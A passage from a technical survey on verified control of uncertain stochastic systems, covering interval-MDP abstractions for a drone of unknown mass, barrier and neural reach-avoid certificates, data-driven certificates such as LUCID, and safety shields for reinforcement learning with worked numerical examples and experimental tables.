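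Each action aims at a target, such as the centre of a cell. An action is available in a cell only if, from every point of that cell, some permitted input would take the drone to the target if there were no noise and the drone had its nominal mass of 1 kg. The computation works backwards from the target to find all the states that can reach it, then checks which cells lie entirely within that set.

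For example, in a model that tracks only the speed *v* of a 1 kg drone, the next speed is 0.9*v* + *u*. The drone can stop in one step from any speed up to about 5.6. The action "stop" is therefore available in the cell from 4 to 5 but not in the cell from 5 to 6, although it would work in more than half of that cell. With cells half as wide, the action would also be available from 5 to 5.5. This is one reason finer grids tend to give better guarantees.

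When position matters too, a single force cannot determine both the next position and the next speed. The states from which the drone can hit an exact target in one step then form a line, which is too thin to contain a cell. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao et al., 2023) solves this by treating two steps as one. If we ignore friction, a stationary 1 kg drone that applies a force of 3 for one second and −3 for the next comes to rest exactly 3 units further on. Grouping steps works for any controllable system, meaning one whose inputs can move the state in every direction over enough steps.

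Most other abstraction methods work forwards. They fix a list of inputs, such as forces of −5, 0 and 5, and compute where each input takes the points of a cell. Points in the same cell can then have different chances of reaching a given next cell. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting errors grow with the length of the task. In the backward method, the controller adjusts the force to the exact starting point. If the mass is known, the next state is always the target plus noise, so the chance of landing in a given cell depends only on the action. A model with 480 cells and 480 actions then has about 230,000 different transition probabilities instead of about 110 million.

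### Two uncertainties in one interval

If the mass is unknown, the drone can miss its target even in still air. How far it misses depends on the mass, the starting point and the force. Because the equation is linear, it is enough to compute the extreme cases. The two extreme masses, four corners of a cell and two extreme forces give 16 misses, and all others lie within the smallest convex shape that contains these 16.

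Adding a noise sample to this shape gives the set of all states the drone could reach with that much wind. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 noise samples. For 700 of them, the whole set lies inside a particular cell, so the drone lands there whatever its mass. For another 150, the set lies partly inside the cell, so the drone may or may not land there. For the last 150, the set lies completely outside. The estimated probability of landing in the cell is therefore between 0.70 and 0.85.

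In general, if *H* is the random set of possible next states and *R* is a cell, then

$$\Pr\{H\subseteq R\}\ \le\ \Pr\{x_{k+1}\in R\}\ \le\ \Pr\{H\cap R\neq\emptyset\}$$

The two counts are estimates of the outer probabilities, so each needs a statistical margin. Badings and colleagues use the scenario approach for the lower bound and Hoeffding's inequality for the upper bound. With an error rate of 1% for each bound, the 1,000 samples give an interval from about 0.635 to 0.898. With 20,000 samples in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.684 to 0.861. The gap between 0.70 and 0.85 comes from the drone's unknown mass, so more wind data can't close it, but weighing the drone would narrow it.

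These intervals are also rectangular, so the model allows a load of 0.75 kg at one step and 1.25 kg at the next. If the drone's load is fixed, the guarantee may therefore be lower than necessary, as it was for the drone that crossed the bay twice in the same wind.

### From a policy to a feedback controller

The intervals complete the finite model, and PRISM computes a robust policy for it. Since the task has a time limit, the policy can depend on the time step as well as the cell. In flight, the controller measures the exact position and speed, finds the cell, and looks up the action. It then solves a small optimisation problem for the force that would bring a 1 kg drone as close as possible to the centre of the target, so the force varies continuously with the drone's state even though the policy is finite.

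Let *V*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *m*, *c*) be the probability that a drone of mass *m* with controller *c* meets the specification from the starting state *x*<sub>0</sub>. Let <u>*V*</u> be the worst-case value computed for the finite model. The theorem that links them is

$$\Pr\{\,V(x_0,m,c)\ \ge\ \underline{V}\,\}\ \ge\ 1-2\beta LM$$

where *L* is the number of cells, *M* the number of actions, and β the error rate for each bound. The outer probability refers to the random noise samples.

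The proof requires that the controller can carry out every action the policy selects from every point of the cell, which the backward computation ensures. It also requires every true transition probability to lie inside its interval, which holds with the stated confidence if the noise samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the wind in flight. The theorem assumes that the linear equation is correct and that the mass is in the given range.

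The paper counts at most *LM* different intervals in this formula, on the grounds that the outcome of an action doesn't depend on the cell where the drone starts. That is true for a known mass, but the miss caused by an unknown mass does depend on the starting cell. A safe count would include the starting cell, which for the drone means about 110 million intervals instead of 230,000. With 20,000 samples and 99% overall confidence, this would raise Hoeffding's margin only from about 0.021 to 0.024, because the error rate is inside a logarithm.

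A high value in the finite model guarantees a high value for the drone, but a low value doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the finite model leaves out many things the drone could do, such as stopping from a speed of 5.3 in the example above. The iterative procedure in Badings and colleagues' work on unknown noise computes lower and upper bounds on the best policy's chance of success in the finite model. If the lower bound meets the requirement, the procedure returns the controller. If only the upper bound does, it collects more samples and tries again. If neither does, it stops and reports that the problem is, with high confidence, unsatisfiable. This result applies only to the finite model, so a finer grid might still contain a suitable controller.

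### What happened when controllers ignored an uncertainty

The experiments tested what goes wrong when a controller ignores either sampling error or parameter uncertainty. All of them were simulations.

To test the effect of sampling error, Badings and colleagues used a drone model with six state variables. The drone had to fly between obstacles to a goal, in turbulence of unknown distribution. The robust controller, computed from the interval model, took a short, narrow path in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence. For each number of noise samples, they also built an ordinary MDP that treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, and they ran both controllers 10,000 times. They report that the ordinary MDP's controller reached the goal much less often than guaranteed, while the robust controller consistently reached it at least as often as guaranteed.

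The experiment on parameter uncertainty used the drone of unknown mass. The drone had to reach position 8 or beyond within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. The comparison controller used the same method but assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. Noise was reduced almost to zero so that any difference between the two controllers would come from the mass. Both used 20,000 noise samples, and computing a controller took about three seconds.

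They called a controller unsafe from a starting state if its simulated success rate was lower than its guarantee. The robust controllers, which allowed for the unknown mass, were safe from every starting state, even when the true mass was well outside the range of 0.75 to 1.25 kg. The controllers that assumed a mass of 1 kg were unsafe from 6% of the starting states when the true mass was at the edge of that range. In sample flights at 0.75 kg, the robust controller reached the goal, while the one that assumed 1 kg left the safe set.

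The 6% is the share of guarantees that were broken, not a crash rate. A guarantee of zero can never be broken, so starting states where neither controller had a guarantee above zero count as safe. The figure therefore doesn't show how useful the guarantees were. There was almost no wind, so bad luck with the wind doesn't explain the errors.

In a second version of the drone, both the mass (0.9 to 1.1 kg) and the spring coefficient (0.4 to 0.6) were unknown. The robust controllers were again safe from every starting state for all parameter values in these ranges, but the controllers that ignored the uncertainty were not.

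Badings and colleagues also applied the method to automated anaesthesia. The model tracks the concentration of the drug propofol in three compartments of a patient's body, with three of the patient's parameters uncertain by 10% either way. The controller had to keep the concentrations within safe limits for 20 steps of 20 seconds. With 8,000 cells, the method found controllers with good guarantees from most starting concentrations, except when the third compartment started above about 8, close to its upper limit of 10. To save time, the program merged similar noise samples into slightly larger sets, reducing 20,000 samples to about 1,000. This makes the intervals a little wider but keeps them valid.

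### Nonlinear systems

The method needs linear equations, but it also allows a disturbance that can take any value in a bounded set at each step, which engineers can use to cover the error of a linear approximation. For instance, air drag often grows with the square of the speed. Between speeds 4 and 5, the straight line 9*v* − 20 differs from *v*² by at most 0.25. If the cell covers only speeds from 4 to 4.5, the line through its endpoints is off by at most 0.0625. Halving the cell's width thus cuts the error to a quarter, but requires more cells. In 2023, Badings and colleagues wrote that the main difficulty was finding a tight bound on this error. They were working on neural networks that would choose the shapes of the cells to keep the error small.

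### When the equations themselves are unknown

The assumption that only the drone's mass is unknown is a strong one. If engineers have only recordings of states and inputs, they can learn the whole equation from them, often with Gaussian-process regression, which fits a probability distribution over functions to the data. For each state, it gives a predicted next state and an error band, which is narrower where there is more data. An abstraction can use this band in the same way that it uses the set of misses caused by the unknown mass. The band is valid only if the true dynamics are as smooth as the engineers assumed.

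Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, list further restrictions of the Gaussian-process methods closest to their own. One requires noise that never exceeds a fixed size, and another requires large disturbances to be about as rare as under a normal distribution. Both require the noise to be simply added to the next state, so gusts whose effect grows with the drone's speed would break this condition.

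Another approach keeps the equation but allows the noise distribution to differ from the samples. The guarantee must hold for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the recorded one. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 700 of 1,000 samples take the drone into a cell, all landing at least 0.2 m from its edge, and the permitted distance is 0.02 m. At most 0.02/0.2 = 0.10 of the probability can then move out of the cell, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching it is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If all 700 landed at least 1 m from the edge, the lower bound would be 0.68.

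Once the finite model is built, interval and L1 sets ignore this distance and treat an error that moves probability to a nearby state the same as one that moves it to a distant state. A Wasserstein ball suits a drone trained at one airfield and flown at another with slightly stronger wind, because the engineers can choose its radius to cover the expected change. Choosing the radius from data alone is less attractive when the noise has many dimensions. In six dimensions, the distance between the recorded and true distributions shrinks roughly as *N*<sup>−1/6</sup>, where *N* is the number of samples, so halving the radius takes about 64 times as many samples.

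Zhang and Soudjani use kernel density estimation, which needs no equation for the system and places a small smooth bump on every recorded transition. To estimate where the system goes from a state *x*, the method takes a weighted average of the bumps, giving the most weight to transitions that started near *x*. The lowest and highest estimated probabilities over a cell form that cell's interval. The noise can have any distribution with a sufficiently smooth density, including the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean.

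Their main theorem bounds the difference between the true probability of meeting a specification and the one computed from data. In simplified form, the bound is

$$T\,\delta\,B\,\mathcal{L}\;+\;T\,n_Q\,\varepsilon_n$$

where *T* is the number of steps, δ the width of a cell, *B* a bound on how fast the transition density changes with the state, 𝓛 the volume of the region the specification concerns, *n*<sub>Q</sub> the number of cells, and ε<sub>n</sub> the estimation error with *n* samples. The first term comes from merging the points of a cell, and the second from the limited data.

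Apart from logarithmic factors, ε<sub>n</sub> shrinks as *n*<sup>−1/(3+*d*)</sup> in *d* dimensions. Halving it takes 32 times as many samples in two dimensions and 512 times as many in six. With Hoeffding's inequality, halving the error bound takes only four times as many, but the bound applies to an estimate of one probability rather than a whole function. In two dimensions, halving the cell width halves the first term but quadruples the number of cells, and with it the second term. To bring the second term down to half its original value, ε<sub>n</sub> must fall to an eighth, which takes about 33,000 times as many samples.

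This result is also weaker than a PAC guarantee in that it is asymptotic, meaning the proof drops terms that vanish as the number of samples goes to infinity. For any finite number of samples, the formula indicates the size of the error but gives no certified bound. The engineers must also supply rough limits on the derivatives of the unknown density and be able to start the system from states chosen uniformly at random, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a drone.

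The simulations agree with the theory. In a one-dimensional example, the density's true maximum rate of change was 0.0968. The method's bounds on it were 0.022 and 0.175 with 10,000 samples, and 0.057 and 0.142 with 100,000. In a two-dimensional model of a bistable switch, the computed probabilities were closer to the true ones with 100,000 samples than with 20,000, for both Gaussian and Cauchy noise.

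Zhang and Soudjani also compared their method with intervals computed from simple counts, and found that theirs had much smaller errors. The comparison favored their method, however, because they computed the intervals with Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose. With 100 samples per transition and 95% confidence, it gives a half-width of 0.22, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.14. Unlike the kernel estimates, the intervals from counts also hold with their stated confidence at that sample size.

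### What each extra dimension costs

Every method in this section divides the state space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 cells in two dimensions, 1,000 in three, and a million in six. A drone model that includes only position and velocity in three dimensions has six state variables. Adding three angles and their rates of change gives twelve variables and a trillion cells.

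The number of transitions can grow faster still. In another experiment, Badings and colleagues controlled the temperature of a five-room building whose radiators had uncertain heat output. The controller had to keep every room within 2.5 °C of 21 °C for five hours. The table shows the size of the finite model for one room, which has two state variables, the temperatures of the room and its radiator.

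| Grid | Transitions, output known | Transitions, output uncertain | Time, output known | Time, output uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 25 | 84,539 | 100,994 | 5.6 s | 5.7 s |
| 35 × 45 | 2.1 million | 2.9 million | 25 s | 30 s |
| 70 × 100 | 51.7 million | 81.8 million | 308 s | 475 s |

With uncertain radiator output, the finest grid has about 19 times as many cells as the coarsest but about 810 times as many transitions, because smaller cells have more available actions and more possible successors. Allowing for this uncertainty had a much smaller effect than refining the grid, making the largest model about 60% bigger and the computation about 50% slower. A model with a million cells and as many transitions per cell as the finest grid would have about 12 billion transitions. Storing two bounds for each would take nearly 190 GB at standard precision, and the computer in these experiments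 had 64 GB.

The building has ten state variables, far too many for a grid. Even a model of two rooms exceeded the computer's memory on the coarsest grid. Badings and colleagues therefore modelled each room separately and treated the heat from neighbouring rooms as an adversarial disturbance. As long as every room stays within its limits, two rooms differ by at most 5 °C, which bounds the disturbance. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of rooms. But each room's controller must work even if the neighbouring rooms jump from the coldest permitted temperature to the hottest at every step, so the method suits systems whose parts affect each other only weakly.

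Adaptive partitions reduce the number of cells by using small ones only where they are needed. A program can start with a coarse grid, compute lower and upper bounds for every cell, and split the cells where the bounds are far apart. Suppose a 10 × 10 grid is fine enough except in 12 cells near an obstacle. Splitting each of these into 100 gives 1,288 cells in total, compared with 10,000 for a uniformly fine grid. The reduction depends on the difficult area being small. Splitting also adds more cells in higher dimensions, since halving a cell along every axis produces four pieces in two dimensions but 64 in six.

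Graphics processors reduce computing time. Within one sweep of robust value iteration, the update for each state uses only values from the previous sweep, so a processor can update thousands of states at once. But even a thousandfold speedup allows only three more dimensions at ten cells each, and the model still has to fit in memory.

The other option, proposed by Badings and colleagues, is to avoid the grid and build the finite model from a Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy that falls as the system approaches its goal. Each state of the finite model would be a ring between two energy levels, so the number of states would not depend on the dimension. In 2023 this was still a plan, and an earlier method of this kind worked only for linear systems without noise.

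## Certificates that prove a given controller safe

The methods of the previous section compute a new controller. Engineers often have one already, such as a neural network trained in a simulator, and want to know how safe it is. They can look for a certificate, a function that assigns each state a number, low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. If this number rises very little on average under the controller, the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. The certificates for finite models listed one number per state. For a continuous system, the certificate is a formula or a neural network, and engineers don't have to compute or store transition probabilities.

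### From a function to a probability

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function *B* that is never negative and meets three conditions, for some constants η below 1 and *c* of at least 0:

$$\begin{aligned}B(x)&\le\eta &&\text{on initial states}\\ B(x)&\ge 1 &&\text{on unsafe states}\\ \mathbb{E}[B(x')\mid x]-B(x)&\le c &&\text{on all states}\end{aligned}$$

Here *x*′ is the next state under the given controller, so the third condition limits the expected rise per step to *c*. The probability of becoming unsafe within *T* steps is then at most η + *cT*. If η is 0.01 and *c* is 0.0005, this probability is at most 0.06 for 100 steps. The bound reaches 1 at 1,980 steps, and from then on it provides no guarantee.

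The proof of the bound uses the sum of *B* and *c* times the number of remaining steps. This sum starts at η + *cT* or less. It never rises on average, because *B* gains at most *c* per step on average while the second term loses exactly *c*. If we stop each run when it first becomes unsafe, or after *T* steps, the average sum at stopping is still at most η + *cT*. Unsafe runs stop with a sum of at least 1 and the others with at least 0, so the share of unsafe runs is also at most η + *cT*.

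If *c* is 0, *B* is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value, and the bound η holds forever. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces the idea to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove stability. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the version with *c* for discrete-time systems.

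Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, use a test system simple enough to work through by hand. Its state is a single number that changes by *x*′ = 0.5*x* + *w*, where *w* is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 0.01. It starts between −0.5 and 0.5, is unsafe at a distance of 0.9 or more from zero, and runs for 15 steps. One possible certificate is (*x*/0.9)². Its expected rise is (0.01 − 0.75*x*²)/0.81, which is largest at *x* = 0, so *c* is about 0.012. Higher powers also work:

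| Certificate | η | *c* | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*x*/0.9)² | 0.309 | 0.0123 | 0.51 |
| (*x*/0.9)⁴ | 0.095 | 0.00055 | 0.90 |
| (*x*/0.9)⁶ | 0.029 | 0.00006 | 0.97 |

All three are valid certificates for the same system. The true probability of staying safe is almost exactly 1, since even from 0.5 the noise would have to exceed 6.5 standard deviations to make the system unsafe in one step. A low guarantee may therefore reflect only a poor choice of certificate.

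### Certificates for a whole set of models

If the engineers have an uncertainty set 𝒫 instead of one model, the third condition must hold for every member:

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[B(x')\mid x]-B(x)\ \le\ c$$

The same proof then holds for every model. It also holds if the model changes at every step, so when the unknown quantity is fixed, such a certificate can be as conservative as one based on a rectangular set.

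A program can check a short list of models one by one, but for a continuous range it needs to find the worst member or bound it. Suppose the factor 0.5 in the test system could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the noise variance anything up to 0.02. With the sixth-power certificate, every term of the expected value grows with both quantities, so checking 0.6 and 0.02 is enough. The constant *c* rises to about 0.0008, and the guarantee falls from 0.97 to 0.96.

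This calculation assumes that the noise is normal. If the engineers know only its mean and a limit on its variance, the sixth power gives no guarantee, because rare but enormous gusts could make its expected value arbitrarily large. The square still works, since its expected value depends only on the mean and variance. For a variance of up to 0.02, it guarantees 0.32 whatever the distribution of the noise. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) treats a similar case, in which the noise has mean zero and the engineers have only an estimate of its covariance. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) models the noise as an opponent who picks a distribution from a given set.

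The condition must also hold at infinitely many states. For polynomials, a solver can try to write the slack in the inequality as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. In the first row of the table, the slack is 0.75*x*²/0.81, which is already a square. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) computes its barriers this way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues write in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) that the technique is restricted to polynomial dynamics and doesn't scale well with the number of dimensions. The technique also isn't suited to neural network controllers.

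### Training a certificate and searching for its mistakes

Žikelić and colleagues make the certificate a neural network as well. They also want to prove that the system reaches a target, so they use a stronger function, a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability *p*, this function *V* must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on initial states and at least 1/(1 − *p*) on unsafe states. At every state outside the target where *V* is at most 1/(1 − *p*), its expected value must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

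For *p* = 0.9, *V* would have to climb from 1 to 10 before the system became unsafe. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average climbs that far with probability at most 1/10. *V* also can't keep falling by ε on average forever, so with probability one the system reaches the target or *V* reaches 10. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9, with no time limit. The method can't prove *p* = 1 when there are unsafe states, because the threshold 1/(1 − *p*) would be infinite.

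Two programs take turns. The learner trains *V* on sample states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. The verifier then tries to prove the conditions for all states. It lays a grid over the state space and uses Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a function can change. If the expected change in *V* varies by at most 20 per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, then a fall of more than 0.2 at every grid point implies a fall everywhere in between. In general the verifier checks

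$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid \tilde x]\;<\;V(\tilde x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\,\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big)$$

at each grid point *x̃*, where τ is the grid spacing and *L*<sub>V</sub>, *L*<sub>f</sub> and *L*<sub>π</sub> are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system's equation and the controller. There is no exact formula for the expected value of a neural network, so the verifier splits the range of the noise into small intervals, bounds *V* from above on each, and weights the bounds by their probabilities.

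Grid points that fail the check go back to the learner as training data, and the next round uses a finer grid. The learner may also adjust the controller. The loop ends when it produces a proof or runs out of time.

Žikelić and colleagues set a three-hour limit for each of three simulated tasks. For comparison, they used an older kind of certificate, which proves only that the system reaches its target, and then worked out what it implied about safety.

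| System | Highest proved probability | Older certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum with noise | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering between two obstacles | 90.4% | None found |

The percentages are the highest requirements for which the loop found a proof, and the controllers may do better in practice.

A second experiment started from controllers that had received a fifth of the training. When the controller was fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three. When the loop could also adjust the controller, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. Much of the method's success thus comes from changing the controller into one that is easier to certify, and the proof applies only to the changed version.

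### Probabilities close to one

A guarantee of 93% is too low for most safety-critical uses, and higher ones quickly become hard to prove. For *p* = 0.999999, *V* must be at least a million on unsafe states. If the nearest unsafe state is half a unit from an initial one, *V* has to rise by about two million per unit somewhere between them. The Lipschitz constant is then at least that large, so the grid must be extremely fine.

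Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of *V* instead. This starts at 0 or less and needs to reach only 13.8, so a slope of about 28 per unit can be enough. The condition on the expected value becomes

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x')}\mid x\big]\ \le\ V(x)-\varepsilon$$

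where *V* now stands for the logarithm. In one of their examples, with a requirement of 99.99%, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which in two dimensions means over 3,600 times fewer points.

They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies the bounds for each layer of the network, as if the worst case in every layer could occur at once. For a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, this gives a bound of 10. Weighting the neurons by their effect on later layers lowers the bound to 6, and a further refinement lowers it to 4, the exact value.

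Their verifier also handles two kinds of failure differently. If a condition is false at a grid point, a finer grid cannot help, so the verifier returns the point to the learner. If the condition is true there but the margin is too small, the verifier splits only that cell.

The table shows the highest probability that each method proved in at least eight of ten attempts, each limited to 30 minutes. The baseline is the paper's own version of the earlier loop.

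| System | State variables | Baseline | New method | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | None | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | None at 90% or above | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | None | 99.99% | 400 s |

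With controllers from four other training algorithms, the loop usually still proved 99.9999% for the two-dimensional systems, but no single choice of settings worked for all of them.

These proofs assume that the equations and the noise distribution are exact. A failure rate of one in a million depends on very rare gusts, which are the part of the noise distribution engineers know least about. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the dynamics for future work. An engineer could allow for some error by requiring the certificate's expected value to fall by more at each step. If the true distribution of the next state is within Wasserstein distance δ of the modelled one, the expected value of an ordinary certificate changes by at most *L*<sub>V</sub>δ, where *L*<sub>V</sub> is the certificate's Lipschitz constant. If *L*<sub>V</sub> is 30 and δ is 0.01, a certificate whose expected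 value falls by more than 0.3 at every step under the model would still fall in expectation under the true distribution.

Engineers can also watch for such errors after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that observes a single stream of states and tests whether the certificate's value still falls on average as it should. It raises an alarm once the evidence against the certificate is strong enough. Gathering that evidence takes time, so the monitor can't replace a certificate that allows for the error from the start.

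### Certificates built from data

LUCID, software by Casablanca and colleagues, uses recorded transitions instead of the system's equations. The transitions start from states spread evenly over the whole space, and each test used 1,000 of them. LUCID uses kernel regression, which is related to the kernel method in the previous section, to estimate the expected value of *B* at the next state.

The barrier is a sum of sine and cosine waves with a few fixed frequencies. All the conditions are then linear in the waves' coefficients, so a linear program can find the coefficients that minimise η + *cT* while checking the conditions on a lattice of points. Because no wave oscillates faster than the highest frequency, a slightly stricter condition on a fine enough lattice implies the original one everywhere. The method therefore uses the frequency limit in place of the Lipschitz constant.

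| System | State variables | Steps | Guaranteed safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear test system from above | 1 | 15 | 93.1% | 1 s |
| First nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 63.2% | 4 min 38 s |
| Second nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 51.6% | 3 min 20 s |
| Overtaking car steered by a neural network | 3 | 5 | 53.7% | 93 min 56 s |

In simulations from selected starting states, the systems stayed safe about 95% to 100% of the time, so the guarantees are far below the real performance. The guarantees also depend on the settings, ranging from 75% to 93% across ten combinations on the linear system.

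A more serious limitation, which Casablanca and colleagues acknowledge, is that the certificates for the two nonlinear systems hold only for the distribution estimated from the data. The published settings for the other two systems don't allow for estimation error either. LUCID can allow for it with a robustness radius, which requires the third condition to hold for every distribution within that distance of the estimate. In the linear program, a radius of *r* increases *c* at every step by *r* times a bound on the size of the barrier. With the published settings, a radius of 0.01 would add at least 0.02 per step for the linear system and cut its guarantee from 93% to about 63%. For the first nonlinear system, it would add at least 0.16 per step, or 0.8 over five steps, which is more than that system's entire guarantee of 63%. Other settings might reduce the guarantees less, but the percentages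 in the table are not PAC guarantees for the real system.

*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) instead trains a neural certificate on whole recorded trajectories and gives a guarantee on how well it generalises to new ones. The method makes no assumptions about the network's structure.

### When the search fails

If time runs out, the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown". The controller may be unsafe, it may be safe but training failed to find a suitable certificate, or the certificate may be correct but the grid too coarse to prove it. The counterexamples don't prove that the controller is unsafe, because they are states where the proposed certificate breaks a condition, and the controller may still behave well there.

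Engineers can simulate a controller to show that it misses its requirement. If it reaches the target safely in only 9,000 of 10,000 independent runs from one starting state, its true probability of doing so from that state is almost certainly below 0.95. It therefore makes sense to simulate first and search for a certificate only if the simulations look good.

Most realistic systems are still too large to certify this way. In the largest test by Badings and colleagues, a system with four state variables, five of ten attempts proved the 99.99% guarantee within 90 minutes. The verifier's grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as a finite abstraction does, so the twelve-variable drone model is far too large. The networks are also small, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) lists scaling, loose bounds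 and complex architectures as unsolved problems for neural network verification in general. These problems make a controller that steers from camera images much harder to certify than one that reads a few sensors.

Better training can reduce the number of rounds. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) bounds each condition over whole cells during training, so training targets the same worst cases a verifier would check. The method still divides the space into cells, and the paper describes enforcing the conditions everywhere as an open challenge.

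### Certificate or abstraction

A certificate is the better choice when engineers want to keep an existing controller or change it only slightly, because an abstraction would replace it with a new one. Certificates also suit tasks without a time limit. Žikelić and colleagues point out that most abstractions accumulate errors at every step, so the finite model has to grow with the length of the task.

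A certificate also takes up much less memory. For a system with two state variables, a network of the size that Badings and colleagues use has about 34,000 parameters. The finest model of a single room in the previous section also had two state variables, and it stored bounds for 82 million transitions. The verifier needs a grid too, but it can discard each cell after checking it.

Abstraction is preferable when there is no controller yet, or when the task is a long temporal-logic formula. It gives a separate guarantee for every starting cell, whereas a certificate usually gives a single guarantee for all initial states. It also returns a lower bound even when the requirement can't be met, so engineers can see how far off they are. If they know the noise only from samples, an abstraction with PAC intervals has a stated confidence, which the published LUCID results lack.

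## Safety limits for controllers that learn or adapt while running

A proof based on a certificate or an abstraction covers one controller, and it no longer applies once that controller changes. Suppose engineers have verified that the delivery robot reaches its dock with probability 0.90 through the corridor. The robot keeps learning in service, gets up the ramp a few times by luck, and switches to that route. The proof is still correct, but only for a policy the robot no longer uses. The engineers could verify every new version, but finding a certificate can take minutes even for a small system, and a learning controller may change after every action. In the interview with Junges, Badings said that his doctoral work mostly concerned systems that stay the same, and that he next wants to work on verifying systems that are still learning, among other questions.

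A shield limits a controller's actions regardless of what the controller learns. It blocks actions whose computed risk is too high and leaves all other choices to the controller. Engineers build the shield from a model and a safety specification, so its proof doesn't involve the controller. The controller can therefore be a neural network too large to verify, and it can optimize for speed, low energy use or any other reward among the actions the shield allows.

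### Shields that rule out every accident

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. In one example, a hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save energy without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres.

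A program finds such limits without using probabilities, by treating control as a game against the environment. It computes the set of states from which the controller can avoid an accident forever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state is in this set.

Engineers can place the shield before the learner, so that the learner chooses from a list of safe actions, or after it, so that the shield replaces each unsafe choice with a safe one. A shield placed after the learner can also be added to a finished controller. If the learner receives the normal reward whenever the shield corrects it, training does not teach it to avoid unsafe actions. Penalising corrected choices discourages unsafe choices but does not rule them out, so the shield has to stay on after training.

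Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game *Seaquest*. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when the submarine must surface, without changing the learner's performance. In the larger grid world, only one version of the shielded learner found the best path, so a learner can be safe without becoming good at its task.

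### Allowing a limited risk

On the ramp, every climb carries some risk of a fall, so a shield that rules out all risk would never let the robot climb. A probabilistic shield compares each action with the safest one available. First, value iteration computes *V*(*s*), the highest achievable probability of staying safe from state *s*. The shield then allows action *a* if

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\ \ge\ \kappa\,V(s)$$

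where κ is a fraction that the engineers choose. The left side is the probability of staying safe if the controller takes *a* now and the safest actions from then on. If the best achievable probability is 0.98 and κ is 0.97, the threshold is about 0.951, so the shield allows an action that scores 0.96 and blocks one that scores 0.94. The safest action always passes, so the controller is never left without a choice.

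Small permitted losses add up because the rule assumes the controller will act as safely as possible after the current step. Suppose a robot can go around each corner without risk or cut it with a 0.03 chance of a fall. Cutting a corner keeps 0.97 of the best achievable safety, so the shield allows it every time. If the robot cuts 20 corners, the probability that it is still upright is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54.

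Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare accident probabilities instead. Their shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no higher than the lowest achievable risk. If δ is 0.5 and the lowest risk is 0.02, the shield allows risks up to 0.04, so it would make the same two decisions as above. If the lowest risk is zero, it blocks every action with any risk. Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices can still make an accident likely.

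The shield was tested on the game *Pac-Man*, where being caught by a ghost counts as the accident. The safety model used ghost behaviour learned from small mazes and left out the dots, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
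|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
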